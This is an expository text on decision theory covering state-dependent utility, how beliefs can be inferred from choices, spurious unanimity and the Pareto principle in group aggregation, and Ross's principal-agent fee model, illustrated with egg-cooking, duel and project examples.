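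If Mr Smith is downhearted, he enjoys everything half as much without his wife. He thinks her chances of surviving are even, so a dollar that he receives only if she lives adds 0.5 to his expected utility, and a dollar that he receives only if she dies adds 0.25. Applying Savage's theorem to this 2 to 1 ratio gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If Mrs Smith relied on the result, she would wrongly conclude that her husband gave her a two in three chance of surviving.

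### Savage's reply

Savage answered that such cases describe the consequences wrongly. For Mr Smith, the consequences are "$50 and my wife is alive" and "$50 and my wife is dead", not just "$50". Once we separate them, he can value them differently without violating the third or fourth postulate.

Savage had already used this approach in his book, in an example that Gaifman and Liu discuss. A woman going on a picnic can buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet, and her preference depends on whether the picnic is near water. Savage says the consequences should be experiences, such as a swim with friends or sitting on the beach "twiddling a brand-new tennis racquet while one's friends swim", rather than owning one item or the other.

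The reply is sensible, and Joyce's test for consequences would require the same redescription. But the redescription creates another impossible constant act, which gives Mr Smith "$50 and my wife is alive" even if the operation kills her. Baccelli also makes a complaint similar to the emptiness objection, that if we can always include the state in the consequence, no preference could violate the third or fourth postulate.

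One could instead give each state its own list of consequences. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains (1997)* takes this approach, arguing that a single list for all states makes no sense when someone might die. But if no consequence occurs in more than one state, we can't compare the value of the same consequence across states, and preferences among acts no longer determine the probabilities.

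### The same preferences with different beliefs

The devastated and downhearted cases are examples of a general problem. Let u(s,c) be the utility of consequence c in state s, which may now depend on the state. In the expected utility sum, this number appears only multiplied by P(s). If Q is any other probability function that gives every state a positive probability, then

P(s)·u(s,c) = Q(s)·[P(s)/Q(s)]·u(s,c).

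We can treat [P(s)/Q(s)]·u(s,c) as a new utility function v(s,c). Every act has the same expected utility with Q and v as with P and u, so the two pairs represent the same preferences.

For example, the original cook gives a good egg a probability of 0.9 and a rotten one 0.1. Suppose a second cook thinks the two are equally likely, and that this cook's utilities are the original cook's multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in the "good" column and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in the "rotten" column.

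| Act | Good (0.5) | Rotten (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Break into saucer | 171 | 15 | 93 |
| Throw away | 140.4 | 16 | 78.2 |

The last column is the same as in the original table, and would be for any other act. A cook's choices among acts therefore could not show whether the cook is confident that the egg is good, or has no idea but cares nine times as much about breakfast when it is good.

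Caring about breakfast in this way would be odd, so the first interpretation is clearly better for the cook. But the second kind of interpretation is correct for Mr Smith. The third and fourth postulates guarantee that some representation exists in which utility doesn't depend on the state, but not that it describes what the person really believes and wants.

Savage's probabilities are therefore unique only if we assume that utility is the same in every state. Without this assumption, according to Baccelli, we can safely conclude only that the decision maker gives positive probability to any event that isn't null, and not even that she thinks one event is more likely than another.

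### Dollars and yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Jay Kadane gave an example in 1990 where it isn't obvious which representation is the natural one. The exchange rate between dollars and yen is different in each of three states. A decision maker is indifferent between winning $1 in the first state, $1 in the second and $1 in the third. If a dollar is worth the same to her in every state, she must think the states are equally likely.

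Suppose she is now offered prizes in yen. One yen is worth 1/100 of a dollar in the first state, 1/125 in the second and 1/150 in the third, so she would rather bet on the first state than on the others. If we assume a yen is worth the same to her in every state, her probabilities must be proportional to these three fractions.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen per dollar | 100 | 125 | 150 |
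| Probability if a dollar has constant utility | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability if a yen has constant utility | 0.405 | 0.324 | 0.270 |

For the last row, the three fractions are 0.01, 0.008 and about 0.00667, which add up to about 0.02467. Dividing each by this total gives the probabilities in the table, which sum to slightly less than 1 because of rounding.

The decision maker prefers 110 yen to $1 in the first state, but $1 to 110 yen in the second. If the prizes include both currencies, these preferences violate Savage's third postulate, so the two currencies can't both have constant utility. However, we can't determine from the postulates which currency to treat as constant. We might choose yen if she lives in Tokyo and dollars if she lives in New York, though both choices may be wrong if prices also differ between the states.

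This matters in finance, where people often bet on events that affect the value of the currency the bets pay in. *When no price is right* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2022) gives exchange rates as a reason for letting utility depend on the state.

### How to recover the beliefs

One response is to stop trying to separate beliefs from values, because the products P(s)·u(s,c) are enough to predict many of the choices that interest economists. They are enough for an observer who only wants to know which bets Mr Smith will take, but not for Mrs Smith, who wants to know what he believes.

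Drèze's solution is to consider people who can influence which state comes about. How hard someone works to bring about a state shows something about how much she wants it that her bets alone can't. In *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, Drèze models a decision maker who chooses both an act and a strategy that nobody else observes and that can affect events. Economists call this situation moral hazard.

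Baccelli illustrates the difficulty with an archer who would happily bet that he will miss, because he can miss on purpose. Suppose the archer hits the target 80% of the time when he tries, and a coin toss decides whether he wins $100 for a hit or for a miss. If he sees the result of the toss before he shoots, he can try for whichever outcome wins, and his chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. If the toss comes after the shot, his chance is 0.5 whatever he does.

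Mr Smith prefers the early toss. Anscombe and Aumann's theory requires him to be indifferent, because they assume that it never matters whether a lottery takes place before or after the true state becomes known. Drèze weakens this assumption. According to the survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, the decision maker in the resulting theory has a set of possible probability functions instead of just one, and her hidden strategy determines which of them applies. This approach doesn't help with Mr Smith's case, because he can't affect the operation.

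Karni and Schmeidler suggest asking about hypothetical situations in which the probabilities are given. For example, a theorist could ask the downhearted Mr Smith to suppose that the operation has an even chance of success, and to choose between $50 if his wife lives and $100 if she dies. He is indifferent, so a dollar must be worth half as much to him if she dies.

The theorist then offers him real bets, which he evaluates using his own probabilities. If he is again indifferent between $50 on her survival and $100 on her death, then

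P(lives)·50 = P(dies)·½·100,

so he thinks that both are equally likely. If it took $200 on her death to make him indifferent, his probability that she lives would be 2/3.

Karni and Schmeidler use real choices to find the products P(s)·u(s,c) and hypothetical choices to find u(s,c), then divide to get P(s). This works only if, given any particular state, the person ranks prizes the same way in real and hypothetical choices. The method identifies the beliefs of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted versions of Mr Smith. For the devastated version, it can show that he ignores bets on his wife's death because the winnings would mean nothing to him, not because he thinks her death is impossible. But it can't recover his probability for her death, because dividing by his utilities doesn't help when money makes no difference to him if she dies.

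The main drawback is that hypothetical questions with a single set of probabilities aren't enough. Mr Smith must also compare situations with different probabilities, such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and it has failed". His preference is easy to state, but nobody could offer him that choice, because both results would have to be certain at once. Baccelli points out that Savage's redescription involves impossible acts, while Karni and Schmeidler avoid those but need choices that nobody could face, even though each option is possible on its own.

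Baccelli doubts that any complete solution can rely on real choices alone when the decision maker has no influence over events. He imagines someone for whom the utility of $x is x in one event, −x in a second, √x in a third and −√x in a fourth. Her preferences in the different events have so little in common that he knows of no way to infer her probabilities from ordinary choices.

A simpler approach is to ask Mr Smith how likely he thinks his wife is to survive. Economists have usually preferred bets because they want to find the beliefs on which people act, and people may say things they wouldn't act on. This is a good reason to check what people say against what they do, but not to ignore what they say. Even Karni and Schmeidler's method relies on honest answers to hypothetical questions.

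### Is utility a real attitude?

Some would say that the search for Mr Smith's true probabilities and utilities is misguided because utility is only a summary of preferences. Savage's theorem shows that a person with coherent preferences behaves as if she had a probability function and a utility function, though, as Pawitan and Lee note, she need not be aware of either. On this view, if the dollar and yen representations both fit all of Mr Smith's preferences, there is no further fact about which is correct, just as there is none about whether Celsius or Fahrenheit is the correct scale.

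This fits well with the idea that economics should study only what people choose. But economists also make claims about beliefs, such as that two traders share the same initial probabilities, and these claims mean little if any probabilities fit the choices equally well. Baccelli calls the assumption of state-independent utility "a metaphysical commitment of sorts", because the alternatives to it can fit the same choices. He also doesn't think simplicity justifies the assumption, since economists drop it in other areas when they aren't trying to identify beliefs.

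The summary view also means that expected utility cannot explain choices. If utility only summarises preferences, then "the cook uses the saucer because it has the higher expected utility" means only that she uses it because she prefers it. A realist thinks that utility measures how much she wants each breakfast, and that these desires and her beliefs together explain her choice.

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015) treats beliefs, desires and preferences as different attitudes that a rational person keeps consistent with one another. He also argues that people can be uncertain how valuable a consequence is. Such uncertainty makes sense if there is something to discover about the consequence's value. Someone who holds the summary view would have to say that these people simply have incomplete or unsettled preferences.

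The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that decision theory could separate belief from desire using empirical evidence. Mongin (2011) defends the more optimistic view that decision theory overcomes some limitations of our everyday psychology. Davidson seems right if the only evidence is choices between acts with fixed probabilities, because the algebra above does not determine the beliefs. Mongin's view is more plausible if we can also use what people say, or how they respond when the probabilities change.

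Even if Mr Smith has real beliefs that we can discover, his utility function may not measure how strongly he wants things. Suppose a cook wants a five-egg omelette half as much as a six-egg one, on a scale where a ruined omelette is 0 and a six-egg omelette is 100. She dislikes risk so much that she is indifferent between five eggs for certain and an 80% chance of six with a 20% chance of a ruined omelette. Savage's method then gives the five-egg omelette a utility of 80, although the strength of her desire for it is 50. Her preferences can still satisfy every postulate, even though she isn't maximising the average strength of her desires. A realist who thinks that rational people should maximise this average needs an argument beyond Savage's theorem.

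It is probably easier to be a realist about beliefs than about the exact strength of desires. Mr Smith can compare his estimate of his wife's chances with the results of similar operations. It is much less clear what evidence, apart from his answers to hypothetical questions, could show that money would be worth exactly half as much to him without her.

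## How two people can rank the same act differently

An act gets its utility from somebody's evaluation of its consequences. For Rosa, the original omelette cook, using the saucer leads to a breakfast with a utility of 95 if the egg is good and 75 if it is rotten. Her friend Hugo, who hates washing up, assigns the same breakfasts utilities of 70 and 50.

The list of utilities that an act yields for a person, state by state, is the act's utility profile for that person. If a is the act of using the saucer, u is Rosa's utility function and v is Hugo's, then

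u∘a = (95, 75) and v∘a = (70, 50).

The notation u∘a means applying a first, to get the consequence, and then u, to get its utility. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) call the resulting profile an option and use it to study when to delegate a decision. Rosa and Hugo agree on the consequence in every cell of the decision table, so their profiles for the same act differ only because their utility functions differ.

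### Four cooks and one egg

Rosa still thinks the egg is good with probability 0.9. Three other cooks each differ from her in one respect. Hugo loses 30 points by washing a saucer, while Rosa loses 5. Mei gives a ruined omelette a utility of 70, while Rosa gives it 0, perhaps because Mei would be nearly as happy with toast. Omar has the same utilities as Rosa but thinks the egg is good with probability 0.97.

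| Cook | Difference from Rosa | Bowl | Saucer | Throw away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | none | 90 | 93 | 78.2 |
| Hugo | washing up costs 30 | 90 | 68 | 78.2 |
| Mei | ruined omelette has utility 70 | 97 | 93 | 78.2 |
| Omar | probability of a good egg is 0.97 | 97 | 94.4 | 78.06 |

Rosa and Hugo rank the consequences differently. Rosa would rather have a six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash than a plain five-egg omelette, and Hugo has the opposite preference. So Rosa's best act is Hugo's worst, although they have the same beliefs about the egg.

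Mei puts all six consequences in the same order as Rosa, because 70 is below the 75 that both give to a five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash. They would therefore always choose the same act if they knew the state, and they differ only when they are unsure of it. If the egg is good, using the bowl is worth 5 points more to each of them than using the saucer, because there is no saucer to wash. This makes the expected gain 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the egg is rotten, the bowl is worth 75 points less than the saucer to Rosa but only 5 less to Mei, so the expected loss is 7.5 for Rosa and 0.5 for Mei. Knowing the order in which someone ranks the breakfasts is therefore not enough to choose for her under uncertainty.

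Omar uses the bowl because of what he believes. Rosa would use it too if her probability for a good egg rose above 0.9375.

### Telling values from beliefs

A neighbour sees Hugo, Mei and Omar each break the egg straight into the bowl. Even if she learned how each ranks the three acts, she couldn't tell Mei from Omar, because both rank the bowl first, the saucer second and the bin last.

She could find out by offering each of them a small prize and letting them choose between winning it if the egg is good and winning it if a wheel stops on one of 95 slots out of 100. Mei should choose the wheel, since she gives the egg only a 90% chance of being good, and Omar should choose the egg. This assumes that the prize is worth the same to each of them whether or not the egg is good, which wasn't true of Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation.

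The neighbour can also test their values without involving the egg. She offers a choice between a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash, for certain, and a spin of the wheel. The wheel gives a six-egg omelette with nothing to wash on 90 slots and a ruined omelette on the other 10. For Omar the certain breakfast is worth 95 and the spin 90. For Mei the spin is worth 97. They agree on the odds of the wheel, so any difference in their choices must come from how they value the breakfasts.

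Inferring Mei's and Omar's utilities from their choices assumes that both maximise expected utility. A cook with Mei's utilities might instead be cautious in Buchak's sense and square the probability of any improvement. She would value the spin at 70 + 0.9² × 30 = 94.3 and take the certain breakfast, as Omar does. A neighbour who assumed that she maximised expected utility would get her utilities wrong.

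### When two people agree about every act

Let one person have probabilities P and utilities u, and another Q and v. If they satisfy Savage's postulates, they rank every act alike exactly when P = Q and

v = k·u + m

for some number m and some positive number k. This follows from the uniqueness part of Savage's theorem and, like the theorem, assumes that utility doesn't depend on the state.

Two people need much less in common to rank the three kitchen acts the same way. A cook who loses 7 points by washing up, but is otherwise like Rosa, gets 91 from the saucer and still ranks the acts as she does. To find a disagreement, we could offer both cooks a choice between a six-egg omelette with a saucer to wash and a spin of a wheel with 94 slots for a clean six-egg omelette and 6 for a ruined one. The spin is worth 94 to both of them, so Rosa would take the guaranteed omelette, which is worth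 95 to her, and the other cook, who values it at 93, would spin. Any difference in values or beliefs leads to opposite preferences between some pair of acts, though the two people may never face that choice.

Because we can choose k and m freely, we also can't compare raw utilities between people. Rosa's 93 for the saucer and Hugo's 68 don't show that she would enjoy it more than he would.

Even the claim that Mei differs from Rosa only about ruined omelettes depends on the scale. If we set Mei's ruined omelette at 0 and keep her clean six-egg omelette at 100, we have to stretch the utilities in between, so they no longer match Rosa's.

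| Consequence | Rosa | Mei, first scale | Mei, stretched scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six eggs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Six eggs, saucer to wash | 95 | 95 | 83.3 |
| Five eggs | 80 | 80 | 33.3 |
| Five eggs, one good egg wasted | 78 | 78 | 26.7 |
| Five eggs, saucer to wash | 75 | 75 | 16.7 |
| Ruined omelette | 0 | 70 | 0 |

On the new scale, Mei seems to mind a ruined omelette as much as Rosa does, but to hate washing up and care a great deal about the sixth egg. Both columns describe the same preferences. We can compare how large one difference is relative to another. For Rosa, going from five eggs and a dirty saucer to a ruined omelette is 15 times as bad as washing a saucer. For Mei the two are equally bad, on either scale. But we can't tell from their preferences among acts whether breakfast matters more to Mei than to Rosa, so anyone who wants to add or average their utilities has to settle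 that some other way.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

People can also rank two acts the same way because they disagree about everything else. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, although either can still back down. For each man, winning has utility 1, no duel has utility 0, and losing, which is fatal, has utility −5. A man who thinks he will win with probability p gives the duel an expected utility of

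p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5,

so he prefers to fight only if p is above 5/6. Both men are at least 85% sure of winning, so both prefer to fight. At least one of them is badly wrong, because their chances of winning can't add up to 170%. If they agreed on the odds, whatever those were, at least one of them would want to back down.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity, where people share a preference but not the reasons for it. He wrote the paper in 1997, and it influenced the duel example. It also gives a general recipe. Take an event E and two consequences c and c′. Act a gives c if E happens and c′ if it doesn't, and act b does the reverse. For anyone with probabilities P and utilities u,

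EU(a) − EU(b) = [P(E) − P(not E)]·[u(c) − u(c′)].

This is positive if both brackets are positive or both are negative. So a person who thinks E is likely and prefers c will agree with a person who thinks E is unlikely and prefers c′.

Mongin points out that in Savage's theory any difference in probabilities, however small, is enough for this, because we can divide events as finely as we like. Rosa and Omar both think the egg is probably good. Let E be the event that the egg is rotten, or that it is good and the wheel stops on one of 46 slots out of 100. Rosa's probability for E is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.46 = 0.514, and Omar's is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.46 = 0.476. Suppose Rosa prefers tea, Omar prefers coffee, and they have to share a pot. Both would rather have tea if E happens and coffee otherwise than the reverse.

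People can prefer the same act even when they disagree about both its consequences and what they value. This is a problem for the Pareto principle, which economists often take for granted. It says that if every member of a group prefers one act to another, the group should prefer it too. In Mongin's main example, everyone in a small, poor country wants a free bridge to its fast-growing neighbour, but for different reasons. Some hope that foreign goods and businesses will end the old way of life, and think the bridge will bring this about. The others treasure the old way of life, and think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businessmen, so the bridge will only make life a little more convenient.

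Mongin thinks their unanimity carries no weight with an outside observer who has to judge for the country. His argument is roughly that

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking the bridge above no bridge.
2. The fact that people prefer the bridge isn't itself such a reason.
3. Under the Pareto principle, the observer may use only the people's preferences and their reasons for them.
4. Here their reasons conflict, and the principle provides no way to choose between them.
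5. So the observer has no reason to endorse the shared preference.

The bridge may still be a good idea. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing to the gentlemen's agreement, not that anyone should stop it. Mongin carefully distinguishes respecting what people decide from concluding that what they prefer is better for them. Even if the two men's consent is a reason to let them duel, it doesn't show that the duel is better for them.

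The second step is the one to resist. Many people would say that a shared preference is some reason to act on it, whatever the preference is based on. This seems much less plausible when the preference rests on a mistake, as we know it does in the duel.

Mongin wants to extend his argument to such cases. Suppose the bridge is certain to destroy the old way of life and make the poor better off. Cynics want the first result but would rather avoid the second, because they worry that the poor will then demand a say in politics. Sentimentalists want the second and regret the first. Both groups think the good outweighs the bad, so both support the bridge. Mongin again denies that the observer should therefore support it. But neither group is wrong about anything, and each gets a result it prefers on balance, as people do in any ordinary bargain.

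Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish trades based on different tastes from trades based on incompatible beliefs. Tastes can't be wrong, so there is nothing suspicious about the first kind of trade, but in the second kind at least one person may be mistaken. They therefore propose to count a unanimous preference only if there is a single belief that would give everyone that preference if they all held it. The duel fails this test because no single probability puts both men's chances above 5/6. The arrangement about tea and coffee also fails, while the case of the cynics and sentimentalists passes.

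### Splitting the difference

Suppose Omar and Mei have to make one omelette together, and Mei trusts the shop less than before and thinks the egg is good with probability 0.6. She would still use the bowl, because with her utilities it is better than the saucer whenever that probability is above 0.5. Omar would use it too. If they average their beliefs and utilities, they get a surprising result.

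| | Probability of a good egg | Utility of a ruined omelette | Bowl | Saucer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 0.97 | 0 | 97 | 94.4 |
| Mei | 0.6 | 70 | 88 | 87 |
| Halfway | 0.785 | 35 | 86.0 | 90.7 |

The compromise favours the saucer, though neither of them wants it. Omar was willing to use the bowl only because he was very confident it would work, and Mei only because she had little to lose if it failed. The compromise uses a lower probability of success than Omar's and a larger loss from failure than Mei's, so neither reason is strong enough to favour the bowl.

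Other compromises might respect this preference, but they will violate another. Teddy Seidenfeld, Jay Kadane and Mark Schervish, who also devised the dollars and yen example above, proved this in 1989 for two Bayesians, meaning two people who each maximise expected utility with their own probabilities and utilities. If the two differ in both, but agree that at least one consequence is better than another, then the only Bayesian rankings that respect all their shared strict preferences are their own two, so the group must adopt one person's ranking entirely.

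Some algebra shows why. Suppose the compromise has probabilities R and utilities w, and both people prefer one particular consequence to another. We can scale all three utility functions so that the better consequence has utility 1 and the worse one has utility 0. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if the compromise respects the preferences both people share among lotteries with known odds, its utilities must be a weighted average of theirs. The same reasoning applies to acts whose consequences are such lotteries, as in Anscombe and Aumann's theory, so the compromise's expected utility for every act must be a weighted average of the two people's expected utilities, with weights α and 1 − α.

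Consider an act that gives some consequence c in state s and the consequence with utility 0 in every other state. For this act the average is

R(s)·w(c) = α·P(s)·u(c) + (1 − α)·Q(s)·v(c).

If c is the consequence with utility 1, this becomes R(s) = α·P(s) + (1 − α)·Q(s), so the compromise must average the beliefs. Acts that give c in every state show that w(c) = α·u(c) + (1 − α)·v(c), so it must also average the utilities, using the same weights. Substituting both into the first equation and cancelling leaves

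α(1 − α)·[P(s) − Q(s)]·[u(c) − v(c)] = 0.

This has to hold for every state and every consequence. The two people differ about the probability of some state and the utility of some consequence, so α must be 0 or 1, and the compromise ranks acts exactly as one of them does.

If two people share either their beliefs or their utilities, the equation holds for any α, and many compromises are possible. Rosa and Omar have the same utilities, so they could settle on any probability from 0.9 to 0.97. Rosa and the original Mei both gave the egg a 90% chance, so they could settle on any utility for a ruined omelette from 0 to 70.

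Mongin proved a similar result for any number of people in Savage's own framework, where the group must adopt one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. A stricter version of the Pareto principle also requires the group to prefer an act if one member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Then the group can't even side with Omar, because it would have to follow Mei wherever he is indifferent, and no Bayesian ranking satisfies all the requirements.

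If utilities can depend on the state, one could choose w separately for each state to make the first equation true, but the compromise's probabilities would then be arbitrary. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, by the same three researchers, shows that if utilities may depend on the state but must still be identifiable, a compromise is possible only under very restrictive conditions.

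### Groups that leave some acts unranked

The theorem assumes that the compromise is itself Bayesian, with one probability function and one utility function. Perhaps a group that hasn't resolved its differences shouldn't have a single function of either kind. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a "cross product rule", which pairs every probability function the group takes seriously with every utility function it takes seriously. For Omar and Mei, this adds two pairs that neither of them holds.

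| | Omar's utilities | Mei's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's probability, 0.97 | bowl 97, saucer 94.4 | bowl 99.1, saucer 94.4 |
| Mei's probability, 0.6 | bowl 60, saucer 87 | bowl 88, saucer 87 |

Somebody with Omar's utilities and Mei's doubts would use the saucer, so the group has no settled preference for the bowl. The rule thus violates the Pareto principle, which requires the group to respect the agreement between Omar and Mei. Levi had earlier used unanimity principles to defend the rule. Seidenfeld and colleagues questioned that defence, and Levi responds to them in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value* (Levi 2022). *Pareto unanimity and consensus* (Levi 2012), first published in 1990, discusses their view that a consensus should preserve every comparison on which the parties agree. Mongin counts Levi among those who would restrict the Pareto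 principle rather than abandon it.

A related approach lets individuals be undecided too. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, a person finds a set of probability functions plausible, and ranks one act at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group of such people can respect unanimity and still give weight to everyone's utilities if at least one probability function is plausible to all of them. If Omar finds probabilities from 0.95 to 0.99 plausible and Mei finds those from 0.5 to 0.7 plausible, their ranges don't overlap, so the group must still ignore one person's utilities.

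This is a much weaker condition than identical beliefs, but it depends on treating all plausible beliefs as equally plausible. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) allows some beliefs to be more plausible than others, and finds that the group can give weight to everyone only if they all consider some belief most plausible. If Omar's single most plausible figure is 0.90 and Mei's is 0.89, the group has to ignore either Omar or Mei, even if they find almost the same range of figures plausible.

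A further difficulty arises if the group also takes into account the comparisons its members decline to make. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider the rule that if no member ranks X at least as high as Y, the group shouldn't either. They show that this rule can fail even when all members have the same set of beliefs. In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them a utility of 0. The reform gives the first politician 30 in one state and −70 in the other, and gives the second politician the reverse. Both find any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for the first state.

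At a probability of 0.8, the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to the first politician. At 0.2, it is worth 10 to the second. So neither can say that the status quo is at least as good, and under the rule the group can't either. But the two politicians' average utility from the reform is −20 in both states, so anyone who weighted them equally would reject it at any probability. Their agreement is spurious, because each relies on a different part of the beliefs they share. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a group following this rule must base its utilities on a single member, unless all the members it gives weight to have the same precise probabilities.

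### Which agreements to respect

According to Mongin, most writers would rather weaken the Pareto principle than let the group be irrational. The ex post school applies the principle only to consequences. The group's utilities then depend on those of its members, but its beliefs can come from any source. This avoids the theorem but leaves open what the group should believe.

Gilboa and colleagues make a more informative proposal, which applies the principle only to acts whose consequences depend on events that everyone considers equally likely, such as spins of a wheel. If all members are indifferent between two such acts, the group must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted combination of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted combination of theirs. The two sets of weights can differ, and further conditions are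 needed to rule out negative weights.

The result about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The result about beliefs is more surprising, because the condition doesn't apply to events on which people disagree. The proof starts with an event to which every member gives probability one half. Whatever they think of tea and coffee, they are all indifferent between getting tea if the event happens and coffee if it doesn't, and getting coffee if it happens and tea if it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent too, so it also gives the event probability one half. The rest of the proof extends this to all events.

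Omar and Mei disagree about the egg, so under this proposal they may use the saucer even though they both prefer the bowl. They still have to decide how to weigh one of Mei's units against one of Omar's. With her stretched scale, the saucer still scores higher in the halfway compromise, but only by 79.9 to 78.5.

Under the no-betting test, by contrast, Omar and Mei's agreement to use the bowl counts, because both would use it if they both thought the egg was good with probability 0.97. By this test, their agreement should not be overruled by the halfway compromise. This doesn't seem a strong reason to use the bowl, since Mei's actual probability is much lower. If they discussed the egg and settled on 0.785, Omar would want the saucer and they would no longer agree.

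However, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) point out in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that averaging beliefs fits badly with learning, because the result can depend on whether people average before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose the egg floats in water, and Omar and Mei agree that a rotten egg is four times as likely to float as a good one. By Bayes' rule, Omar's probability that the egg is good falls from 0.97 to 0.89 and Mei's falls from 0.6 to 0.27, so their average is 0.58. If they average first and then update, the probability falls from 0.785 to 0.48. A geometric average, which Franz Dietrich defends, avoids this discrepancy.

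A worse problem is that people may agree on a probability only because each lacks information that somebody else has. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Suppose one ball in ten is white. A person who drew a white ball will answer 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white, while a person who drew a black ball will answer 0.9.

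If both people answer 0.1, any average of their answers is 0.1. But the observer can infer from the answers that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even. The observer should therefore conclude the opposite of what the two people believe, even though they agree completely and for the same reason. They would also change their minds if they heard each other's answers.

Pivato and Tchouante respond by treating the group's values and its beliefs as separate problems, one ethical and one about evidence. For values, they use events to which even people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probability. For example, people who disagree a lot about tomorrow's temperature will almost all give a probability close to one in ten that its sixth decimal digit is a zero. If the group follows its members' unanimous preferences between acts that depend on such events, in the limit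 where the disagreement about probabilities vanishes, its utilities must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. This condition doesn't restrict the group's beliefs.

A second principle, for beliefs, applies to acts with only two possible consequences, which all members rank in the same order. If everyone maximises expected utility, the group's probabilities must then be a weighted average of the members' probabilities. This principle still seems to go wrong with the urn, where both people would rather bet on an odd number of white balls than on an even one. But a group can accept the principle about values without accepting the one about beliefs. The two people at the urn could agree on how much weight to give each other's utilities, then tell each other what they drew.

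## Principals and agents in economic models

People often leave a decision to someone else, as a patient does with a doctor or a shareholder with a manager. Economists call the person who delegates the principal, and the person who chooses on her behalf the agent. *The Economic Theory of Agency* (Ross, 1973) gave an early model of this relationship, in which a single decision table has two utility functions, one for the principal and one for the agent.

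The agent picks an act a without knowing the state s. The act and the state together determine the output w(a, s), which is an amount of money. The agent receives a fee f(w), agreed in advance, and the principal keeps the rest. The principal's utility is u(w − f(w)) and the agent's is v(f(w)), so each cares only about their own share of the money. Ross assumes that neither utility function depends on the state and that the principal and agent assign the same probabilities, so P = Q.

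For example, suppose the agent can choose a safe project, which always pays 100, or a risky one, which pays 240 if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely. The agent's fee is 20% of the payoff. The principal is risk-neutral, so her utility is the money she keeps. The agent's utility is the square root of his fee, so he is risk-averse.

| Project | Principal's utility profile (strong, weak) | Agent's utility profile (strong, weak) | Principal's expected utility | Agent's expected utility |
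|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (80, 80) | (4.47, 4.47) | 80 | 4.47 |
| Risky | (192, 0) | (6.93, 0) | 96 | 3.46 |

The principal wants the risky project, but the agent chooses the safe one. They agree on the odds and on what each project would pay, and both prefer more money to less. Like Rosa and Mei, they would make the same choice if they knew the state.

The problem would disappear if the fee could depend directly on the act, because the principal could refuse to pay for anything except the risky project. Ross rules this out because he thinks the theory would otherwise lose much of its interest. Principals usually see the results of a decision more easily than the decision itself. (In this small example the output gives the agent away, since only the safe project pays 100, but few real cases are so simple.)

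### The similarity condition

The principal can also try to choose a fee that makes the agent want what she wants. We saw in the last section that two people with the same probabilities rank all acts alike if one person's utilities are a rescaling of the other's. Ross applies this to the two shares of the output. His similarity condition, which he credits to the economist Robert Wilson, requires that

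u(w − f(w)) = k·v(f(w)) + m

for every output w, where k is a positive number and m is any number. The principal's expected utility from an act is then always k times the agent's, plus m, so he chooses the act she likes best.

With k = 10 and m = 0, the condition for our example becomes √f = 0.1(w − f). Solving for the fee gives 38.2 on an output of 100 and 127.2 on an output of 240. The table compares this fee with the original one and with a third, which also satisfies the condition, with k = 1,000 and m = −4,450.

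| Fee | Fee on 0, 100 and 240 | Agent: safe, risky | Principal: safe, risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.2w | 0, 20, 48 | 4.47, 3.46 | 80, 96 |
| √f = 0.1(w − f) | 0, 38.2, 127.2 | 6.18, 5.64 | 61.8, 56.4 |
| √f = 4.45 + 0.001(w − f) | 19.6, 20.5, 21.8 | 4.53, 4.55 | 79.5, 99.3 |

With the second fee, both people prefer the safe project. The agent would have chosen it anyway, so the fee has changed only the principal's preference. She now keeps so little of the 240 that the risk isn't worth taking. She is also worse off, because she gets only 61.8 from the safe project, when she would have had 80 from it under the original fee.

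The third fee is much better. It is almost a flat wage, with a very small bonus for higher output, so the principal bears nearly all the risk, which she doesn't mind. Both prefer the risky project, and both expect more than they would get if the agent took 20% and chose the safe one. Similarity therefore guarantees that the two agree, but the agreement can be good or bad for her.

A fee is Pareto efficient if no other way of sharing the output would make one person better off without making the other worse off. Ross shows that any two of similarity, Pareto efficiency and a linear fee (a fixed sum plus a fixed share of the output) imply the third. His proof applies only when both people dislike risk, so it excludes the principal in the example. If she also had square-root utility, her utility under the original 20% fee, √(0.8w), would always be twice the agent's, √(0.2w). The fee would then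 satisfy all three conditions, and she would want the safe project too.

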